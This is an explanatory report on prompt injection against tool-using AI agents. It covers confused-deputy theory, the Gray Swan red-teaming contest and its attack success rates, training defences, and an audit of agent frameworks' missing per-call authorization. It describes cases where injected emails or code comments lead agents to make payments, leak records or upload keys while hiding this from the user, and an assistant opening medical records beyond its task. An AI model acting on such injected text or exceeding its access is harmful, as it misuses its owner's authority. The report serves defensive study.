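# Untrusted inputs and the limits of permission systems, firewalls and user intent as controls on autonomous agents

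## How security controls decide who may act, and what changes when a language model acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading results and calling software tools, to carry out a task for a person or an organisation. People connect agents to their mailboxes, files, code and bank accounts, which the agents use with their owners' rights. Agents also read a lot of untrusted input, which is any text, image or tool result whose author is not the party the agent works for. Examples include emails, web pages and shared documents written by other people. Because a language model takes its instructions in ordinary prose, untrusted input can change what an agent does with its owner's rights, which security researchers call prompt injection.

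The number of tools available to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and outside software. A growing share of those tools take actions rather than only fetch information. The controls on them are mostly much older. Permission systems, firewalls and consent prompts date from a time when a person, or a program with fixed behaviour, made every request.

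### Guards, doors and credentials

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave computer security much of its vocabulary. They pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. The guard admits anyone who can produce something that matches what the guard already knows, such as a password or a name on a list. They used "principal" to mean the party that holds an authorisation and must answer for its use. For agents, a slightly narrower sense is more useful, in which the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose rights justify the action.

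Two of the paper's eight design principles come up often in writing about agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job needs. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but may not print the full passenger list. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder write that this requires "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". In 1975 that meant knowing which user or program had sent the request, but with an agent it is much less clear what the source is.

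A permission system applies the guard model directly. It looks up which operations are open to the identity behind a request, then allows or refuses the request. Many permission systems control access only to whole tools, so a program with the right to send mail can send any message to anyone. Per-call authorization checks each action along with its argument values, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment.

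A network firewall works on connections. It compares the address, port or domain at the other end with a list and lets the connection through or drops it, usually without regard to the meaning of what passes along it. (Web browsers keep websites apart by a rule of their own, the same-origin policy.)

A consent prompt shows a person a proposed action and waits for a click. The software can detect the click, but not whether the person read or understood the text. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be so easy to use that people would apply it "routinely and automatically". Automatic use is fine for a door lock but bad for a consent prompt, because someone who clicks automatically has not judged the proposed action.

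All of these controls rely on a credential or a click as evidence of what the person behind it wants. If a payment request arrives with the right password, the password's owner presumably wants the payment. This assumption is mostly sound for a person at a keyboard, because the person who holds the password also writes the request. It is mostly sound for an ordinary program too, because a programmer decided in advance what the program would do. The assumption obviously can fail when someone steals the password, but it can also fail without any theft.

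### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues also made the compiler record which language features people used, in a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.

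SYSX also held a file named BILL, which contained the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Every check in this sequence gave the correct result. The user had the right to run the compiler, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, writing that it "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It should have used the licence to write statistics and the rights of whoever ran it to write debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which applied. Security researchers now use "confused deputy"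 for any program that is led to misuse its authority by someone who lacks that authority.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs do not work. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the directory SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse to write to BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file there. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing one of its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and to need authority over things other than files.

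Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user with no right to BILL has no capability for it to supply, and so cannot mount the attack. This works because the programmer knows which line of the compiler writes statistics and which writes debugging output, and can attach the proper capability to each.

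*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the story to a formal definition. Let U be the user, D the deputy and (o, r) a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises (o, r).

The definition is too broad. All four conditions also hold when an ordinary user runs the compiler and it adds a line to STAT, which is exactly what Tymshare wanted. The conditions leave out whether the party that granted the privilege meant it for this use. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts that element first when it applies the idea to agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

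### The agent loop

In a compiler, one can find the line of code where the two authorities mix. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works and shows why an agent has no such line.

The software around the model, often called the harness, first assembles a list of items. Each item has one of these roles, in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user or assistant. The system prompt and the developer's instructions set out how the agent should behave, and the user's request comes after them. The list is then converted into a single sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for pieces of text. The model adds tokens that form either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and argument values. The harness, rather than the model, runs the tool. It then appends the output to the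 sequence and queries the model again, repeating this process until the model produces a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before it, at least until the conversation grows so long that the harness has to compress it. A web page that the agent opened at its second step is therefore still in the sequence at its fortieth. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

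a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

Here a_t is the action at step t, which the harness draws from the language model f. The action depends on the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the agent's stored memory M. The user's wishes are in p and the stranger's web page is in Tr, so both influence which action is drawn. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, describes the user's request and the attacker's text as the same kind of tokens.

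The roles do affect what a model does, because developers train models to give more weight to a system prompt than to a document. Surapani and colleagues accept that this training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often. They do not count it as enforcement, because a trained preference only makes an outcome likely, and enforcement has to guarantee it. They add that training leaves no record of a decision to audit.

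### Prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" predates most agents. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation redirected the model. Willison later credited the term to a user named himbodhisattva, who had written of a "prompt-injection attack" that May. In these early cases, the attacker was the person typing the prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed, on Bing's GPT-4 chat among other systems, that an attacker could also steer a model remotely by placing text where the model was likely to retrieve it.

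Writers still distinguish between direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, a user gives the model input that conflicts with higher-priority instructions, typically the system prompt of the company that deployed it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no contact with the model and leaves text that the agent will read during someone else's task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by the presence of a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI, so its definition mainly describes the indirect form. This is also the form that makes an agent a confused deputy, because the agent has rights over the user's accounts and the author of the text does not.

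Siu and colleagues define indirect injection as a case where an agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They object to the broader definition adopted by several benchmarks, which counts any data containing an instruction as an attack. A user may want an agent to follow the instructions in a file, and a defence built on the broader definition would block that. The same command to delete a file can be routine housekeeping in one case and sabotage in another. The narrower definition seems right, but to recognise an attack under it, a control needs information about where the instruction came from and what the user was trying to achieve, which a comparison of credentials does not provide.

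Surapani and colleagues list the differences between the agent and Hardy's compiler. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority comes through a chain of people, companies and programs. The adversary's request reaches the agent inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler received it as an explicit parameter. This last difference matters most for Hardy's remedy because, although capabilities can still limit what an agent can reach, no programmer can mark the point where the agent stops acting on the user's request and starts acting on the email.

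### Why databases have a cure and language models do not

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For years many websites built their queries by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL into a form could add commands of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately, as a value. The database engine then handles the input as a value even if it looks like SQL. This works however cleverly the attacker writes, because the engine does not have to recognise an attack.

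In his 2022 post, Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one parameter for instructions and others for blocks of data that the model would treat differently. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture of current models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took the same position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a cure. A database engine treats commands and values differently by design, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can scan for suspicious text, train models to prefer instructions over data, or mark the data as data, but he regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the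 technology does not make. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and planning for a risk that will remain. OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), likewise called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

People, like language models, have no separate channel for instructions. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and also demands the contents of the cash drawer. The clerk hears both requests in the same voice but hands over only the burger. The lack of a separate channel therefore cannot fully explain why models fall for these attacks, and judgement about context must matter a good deal. Schneier and Raghavan do not expect models to have that judgement soon. They write, in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that resistance "requires fundamental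 advances in AI science". OpenAI is more hopeful in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). It likens the attacks to confidence tricks played on employees, expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist them better than a person would, and reports that most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

The NCSC's argument shows that nobody can give the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. It doesn't set a minimum for how often attacks succeed. That rate has to be measured, as in a public contest against thirteen frontier models. But a low rate offers less protection than it seems to when an attacker can send the same email to ten thousand agents.

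The two organisations give similar advice on what to do in the meantime. David C wants deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps the refunds he can issue because it expects customers to mislead him sometimes. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule would work, but according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, its author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

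### A supplier's email

Suppose the finance manager of a small firm uses an agent that can read and send mail, open files and make payments from the firm's account. She asks it to summarise the day's invoices. One new message, from a regular supplier, includes an invoice for £1,200 and asks the firm to pay today and send its order records for the last quarter.

Nothing about this email need be dishonest. But the manager asked for a summary, and if the assistant pays the invoice it acts on the supplier's wishes with the manager's authority. Had she written "settle today's invoices", the same payment to the same account would have been exactly what she wanted. The controls receive the following information about the payment:

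| Control | Information that reaches it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | The assistant's account and the name of the payment tool | Payment goes through: the manager has switched the tool on |
| Per-call authorization | The payee and the amount as well | Payment goes through if the supplier is an approved payee and the sum is under the limit |
| Network firewall | The address of the bank's server | Connection opens, as it must for any payment |
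| Text filter, which some vendors call an AI firewall | The wording of the email | No alarm: most invoices ask for payment |
| Consent prompt | The manager's click, after she has seen the payee and amount | Depends on whether she reads the prompt and recalls what she asked for |
| Intent check, which compares an action with the user's request | The manager's request and the proposed payment | Can detect the mismatch, because she asked only for a summary |

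The bank cannot detect the problem either. Surapani and colleagues trace a very similar path from an invoice summary to a payment, where the receiving service authenticates the caller correctly but has no way to tell that a stranger's text prompted the payment. They describe a general trade-off in which a control close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce anything, while a control close to the resource has the power but lacks the information. The intent check does best in the table, but only because the manager's request was precise. If she had written "deal with the supplier mail", the check would have had little to compare the payment with.

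Controls that don't take intent into account can still prevent a lot of harm. The Texas slides describe an agent that reviews a stranger's code, where a comment in the code tells it to upload a secret key. A limit on which files the agent can open keeps it from reading the key, and a limit on network destinations blocks the upload, even if the model tries to follow the comment. In the supplier's case, a £500 cap on payments would similarly block the payment, but it would also do so when the manager did want to settle her invoices.

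The supplier's other request, for the order records, is harder to contain. The assistant is permitted to open those files, and the firm writes to this supplier every week, so any sensible allowlist would include the address. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission monitor that ignores both the content and the quantity of data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and open to outside observation. The supplier's inbox is such a destination. To let the assistant answer suppliers while keeping the order records private, the firm needs a control that examines what the replies contain.

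## A public contest to hijack thirteen frontier models

Developers can train a language model to distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's text more reliably, but nobody can guarantee that it always will. Most other controls on an agent work outside the model and matter when this training fails. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often it fails by paying people to attack thirteen frontier models, the most capable then available.

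### Training a model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by researchers at OpenAI, compares a language model to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of privilege. The paper proposes doing the same for text, so that when two instructions conflict, the model defers to the one from the more privileged source. The researchers generated artificial examples of such conflicts, using three levels of privilege, and trained GPT-3.5 on them.

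Later work has stayed close to this design. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), earlier published recipes stopped at three or four levels, and none penalised serious violations more heavily than minor ones. The paper's own recipe has five levels. But a hierarchy mostly ranks text by the channel it arrives through, which often doesn't show who wrote it. The finance manager's own notes and her supplier's email both reach the assistant as tool output, so both get the same rank.

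*SecAlign* (2024) treats resistance to injection as a preference that a model can learn. Developers usually teach preferences by having people choose between pairs of answers. Here nobody has to choose, because the better answer is always the one that responds to the user's instruction. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives an improved recipe, which produced an open model with 70 billion parameters:

1. Take an ordinary training example that consists of an instruction and some data, such as a request for a summary and the article to summarise.
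2. Pick a second example at random and insert its instruction and data at a random position in the first example's data. The result, x, is an input that contains an injection.
3. Have the original model answer each example separately. Its answer to the first is the preferred response, y_w, and its answer to the second is the rejected response, y_l.
4. Train the model on many such triples (x, y_w, y_l) to favour y_w over y_l.

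The last step uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the frozen copy does. The model itself wrote both answers, so they are already in its usual style, and training should change little except how it treats injections. Placing the injections at random positions keeps the model from learning to ignore one part of a document. The finished model takes no more compute to run than before.

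The recipe teaches a model to ignore instructions, so it may not protect against an email that contains none and only claims the user has already agreed to something.

### A score for separation

Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model separates the two kinds of text in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*. Their test, which *ASIDE* (2025) reuses, has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. The tester adds a probe, which is a short unrelated instruction, and runs each pair twice. In one run the probe is in the instruction part, where the model should carry it out. In the other it is in the data part, where the model should not. The separation score is

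(probes carried out as instructions but not as data) / (probes carried out as instructions)

The denominator prevents a model from scoring high by ignoring every probe. If a model carries out 8,000 probes when they appear in the instructions and ignores 6,000 of those same probes when they appear in the data, it scores 0.75.

Siu and colleagues pointed out that a perfect score would not always be desirable, since users sometimes want an agent to follow the instructions in a file. The score is also a weak measure of security, because the probes are harmless and nobody rewrites them after a failure, as an attacker would.

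### How the contest worked

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest. Anthropic proposed it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), advised on the scoring. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. After Gray Swan removed duplicates, 271,588 attempts remained, of which 8,648 had succeeded.

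The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent called tools for jobs such as shopping, finance or health care; in 15, it worked on a software project; and in 8, it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task. The participant could write in one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as an email or a product review, and the agent then took one turn, which could include several tool calls.

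To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, an email assistant had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. A program checked the action by comparing the agent's tool calls with the target, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7. Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of these checks.

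Gray Swan asked the companies to switch off any filters they normally run alongside their models, so the results reflect the models' own resistance to attack. Participants saw the models under random names, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. This makes it unlikely that the best performers did well merely because few people attacked them.

### Results by model and setting

Participants hijacked every model at least once. In the 37 scenarios used after a pilot round, their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT models also did well. Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

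Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. A single model's rate could differ sharply between settings, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it was 16.2% when the model operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools.

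General ability, as measured by scores on a hard science test, correlated only weakly with attack success rates, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more for resistance than a model's raw capability. This is encouraging for defenders because developers can change those methods.

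Participants successfully attacked Meta's SecAlign model, one of the thirteen, in at least 25 scenarios. It could attempt at most 33, because it cannot read images. The figure of 25 comes from a collection of successful attacks that Gray Swan later assembled for reuse, which holds 217 against SecAlign and keeps at most nine for each model in each scenario. The contest did not include the same model without the preference training, so the training may still have helped a good deal.

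The concealment rule makes all these rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Those actions can do damage even when the agent admits them, as when it sends money to a stranger. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5% rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed that check, so its 0.5% rate corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts.

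Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, which seems too strong. They reason that participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers rarely know that much. But besides the concealment rule, the average includes every beginner's failed experiment, while a skilled attacker who has found something that works will reuse it. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks against the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again.

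### Attacks that carry over between models

Gray Swan reran its collection of 2,679 successful attacks against all thirteen models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 was vulnerable to 2.5% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 45% and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL to 53%. These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

Attacks carried over mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. Only 44 attacks in the collection came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, but they worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this pattern. An attacker usually cannot tell which model will read an email, but an attack that beats the most resistant model will often work on the others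 too.

Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. One group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of weaknesses in how developers train models to follow instructions, and recommend defences around the model as well as better training.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

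P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

since all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The lowest and highest rates from the contest give these results:

| Attempts | At p = 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | At p = 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, attackers succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38.2% for ten attempts and 99.2% for a hundred.

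The formula gives too high an answer because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 9.4% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 4.7%, but even a hundred attempts will break only about half the scenarios. The same problem arises whenever p varies between scenarios and the formula uses its average. Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the formula implies, though 63% is still high. Successes in the contest kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, and *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports no sign of a plateau.

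At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who sends one email to each of ten thousand agents would hijack fifty of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### System cards since the contest

Developers publish a report called a system card with most new models, and some of these now include hijacking rates. Early in 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer to publish such rates, broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, so most of the detailed figures are for Claude models. They come from the VentureBeat article, a second report by the German news site The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*), and a summary of a system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

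| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, restricted environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
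| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | not given | 0% | The Decoder |

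The rates have clearly fallen in coding and on Gray Swan's test, and in the browser they have reached zero. The table has no separate figure for any later model on computer use, the setting in which Opus 4.6 did so badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in the autumn, calls it the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, although the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November.

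Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a fair sample of what agents meet, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% despite the result of zero. By the repeated-attempts formula, all 129 attacks would still fail 5% of the time at that rate. Part of the gain on Gray Swan's test may also come from familiarity with the attacks. After the contest, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models to train against, but kept some back to protect the benchmark.

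The figures for OpenAI and Google come mostly from outsiders and describe models that both companies have since replaced. When Gray Swan reran its collection of attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's report on Opus 4.5 gave attack success rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models, which should make comparison easier. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the arena among the outside tests of the company's first open model.

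Independent tests in late 2026 found much higher attack success rates than Anthropic's system cards report. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several model families, a language-model judge found that attacks had compromised 19.6% of runs on average. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that turn technical documents into compliance records. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% against GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Four categories of attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so most of its failures came from the other categories. Three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters failed between 84% and 90% of the time. A firm that runs its agent on such a model gets almost none of the protection that the system cards describe.

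## Tool permissions in three agent frameworks

The harness runs a model's tool calls, so even a firm with an easily hijacked model could be safe if its harness refused the right ones. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three agent frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general-purpose libraries, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit, from June 2026, covers fixed versions of their public code and examines only whether anything checks the values in a tool call before the tool runs.

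### From model output to payout

All three frameworks have tool gating by default, which limits which tools an agent can use. (Mellafe Zuvic calls it capability gating, but these are not capabilities in Hardy's sense.) None has per-call authorization by default, which would check whether the agent may use the values in a particular call. The frameworks also use schemas, which describe the form that a tool's arguments must take, but a schema that only requires an account number to be text would accept an attacker's account number.

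Suppose an online shop's agent has a tool for changing the account that receives the shop's payments, and untrusted text leads the model to propose an attacker's account. In LangChain, a parser turns the model's output into a tool name and arguments. The software looks up the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. LangGraph does much the same through a different component. Developers can attach functions that observe each step, but these can't reliably block the call. Developers can also add a step where a person must approve the call, though LangChain doesn't include one by default.

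LlamaIndex works in nearly the same way. It checks that the named tool exists and then passes the model's arguments to it. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a message saying so to the model and does not treat the request as a security event. A person sees the call before it runs only if the tool's author wrote that step into the tool.

The Stripe toolkit has two coarser limits: a fixed list of permitted actions and a restricted key that gives access to only some of Stripe's functions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency or customer the model supplies. Stripe also runs a remote server for agents, which may have further checks that are not in the public code.

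In Mellafe Zuvic's test, the payout request changed the account when run through LangChain's real code. The test used a mock shop, and a fixed output took the place of a hijacked model. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result, while the finding about Stripe is based on reading the code.

The three frameworks leave authorization to the developers who build on them. This isn't a bug in the usual sense, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report it as one. It is partly reasonable, because a general-purpose library cannot know which accounts a particular shop has approved. But a library could refuse every payment until the developer supplies a list of approved accounts. Instead, if a developer never considers authorization, an agent built on any of the three will accept any account.

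### How often models make the attempt

The missing check matters only if models propose such calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports that, in a test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. The cheaper models are those whose price suits high-volume work, but Mellafe Zuvic had no information on which models companies use.

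These rates measure attempts rather than successful breaches. The tests ran in a sandbox that no money or secrets could leave, and they counted an attempt as soon as the model issued the forbidden call or gave equivalent proof. Whether an attempt does harm depends on the software that receives it, and under LangChain's default settings the payout attempt would succeed every time.

Individual models also varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o mini made the attempt in every trial and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, and both groups included models with unusually high rates. The source gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. The figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's much lower ones because the contest counted attempts and successes differently. The attack text also makes a large difference. In separate paired tests, GLM-4.7's attempt rate rose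 from 28.3% with a crude text to 100% with one fitted to the agent's task.

### ScopeGate's five checks

To fill the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and allows or refuses each call. No language model takes part in the decision. It applies five rules in order:

1. **Scope.** The operator's policy must name the tool. ScopeGate refuses any tool that the policy leaves out, including one with a slightly misspelled name.
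2. **Allowed values.** The policy can give a list of permitted values for an argument, and the value in the call must be on it. The payout request fails here, because the list holds only the shop's own verified account.
3. **Money ceiling.** For a tool that moves money, the amount a must be a finite number with 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling.
4. **Idempotency.** Some calls need an idempotency key, which is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The key has to come from the trusted part of the application.
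5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every earlier check. If an error occurs at any point, it refuses.

The wording of the third rule corrects a mistake in an early version, which refused an amount if it was greater than the ceiling. NaN, the special value computers use for results that are not a number, is not greater than anything, so the rule accepted it. The current version requires the amount to be inside the range, which NaN never is.

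The policy has to come from outside the model. If a model could add accounts to the list, the text that led it to propose the attacker's account could also lead it to approve that account. Mellafe Zuvic extends this requirement to indirect influence. No part of the policy may derive from any model's output, even output produced long before the conversation, and the policy must not change during the conversation. A firm that has a language model compile its list of approved suppliers from old invoices fails to meet this demanding condition.

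In return, ScopeGate's decision does not depend on why the model made the request. It refuses the attacker's account whether the model read a malicious email or someone planted a hidden trigger during its training.

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed attack vectors, including altered names, wrong data types and unusual amounts, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. In a second test, another language model attacked for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 harmless ones, and ScopeGate allowed only the harmless ones. Two cheaper models attempted the payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused it each time.

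The zeros are good evidence about the code but weaker evidence about how the control would work in a real business. The second check looks up a value in a fixed list, and persuasive writing can't change the result, so the tests could mainly reveal programming errors like the one with NaN, not whether an operator had written a sensible policy. The false positive rate was also zero in ten legitimate calls, but all ten must have used values the policy already permitted, or ScopeGate would have refused them. The test therefore didn't include legitimate payments to someone not yet permitted by the policy, which a real shop sometimes has to make.

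### When the user holds the right

Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy much as *Proof-of-Continuity* does. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (s₁, s₂) ∈ R means that s₁ may access s₂. When an agent accesses a target at a user's request, it acts as a confused deputy if

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

Sometimes an agent is allowed to access a target but its user is not. For example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database might ask an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access because it does administrative work there. A permission system can prevent this by requiring both the user and the agent to have access.

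That remedy would not stop the payout. The shop's owner has the right to change the shop's account, so (s_user, s_target) is in R and the condition fails. Whoever wrote the untrusted text lacks that right, but the condition doesn't include that person. To include them, the software would have to know whose text caused the call. Siu and colleagues describe two functions that would provide this information. One identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for an action, and the other traces each input to its source. They regard the first as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. ScopeGate doesn't attempt the first function, and stops the payout only because the account is not on the list.

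A permission check does not block an attack if the values the attacker wants are on the approved list. ScopeGate could therefore let the finance manager's assistant pay an approved supplier when she had asked only for a summary.

An agent can also misuse an access right without an attacker. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that, when asked for recipe suggestions, opens the user's medical records to look for dietary restrictions. Both the user and the assistant have access to the records, but suggesting recipes does not require them. The same query would be proper if the user had asked for medical advice.

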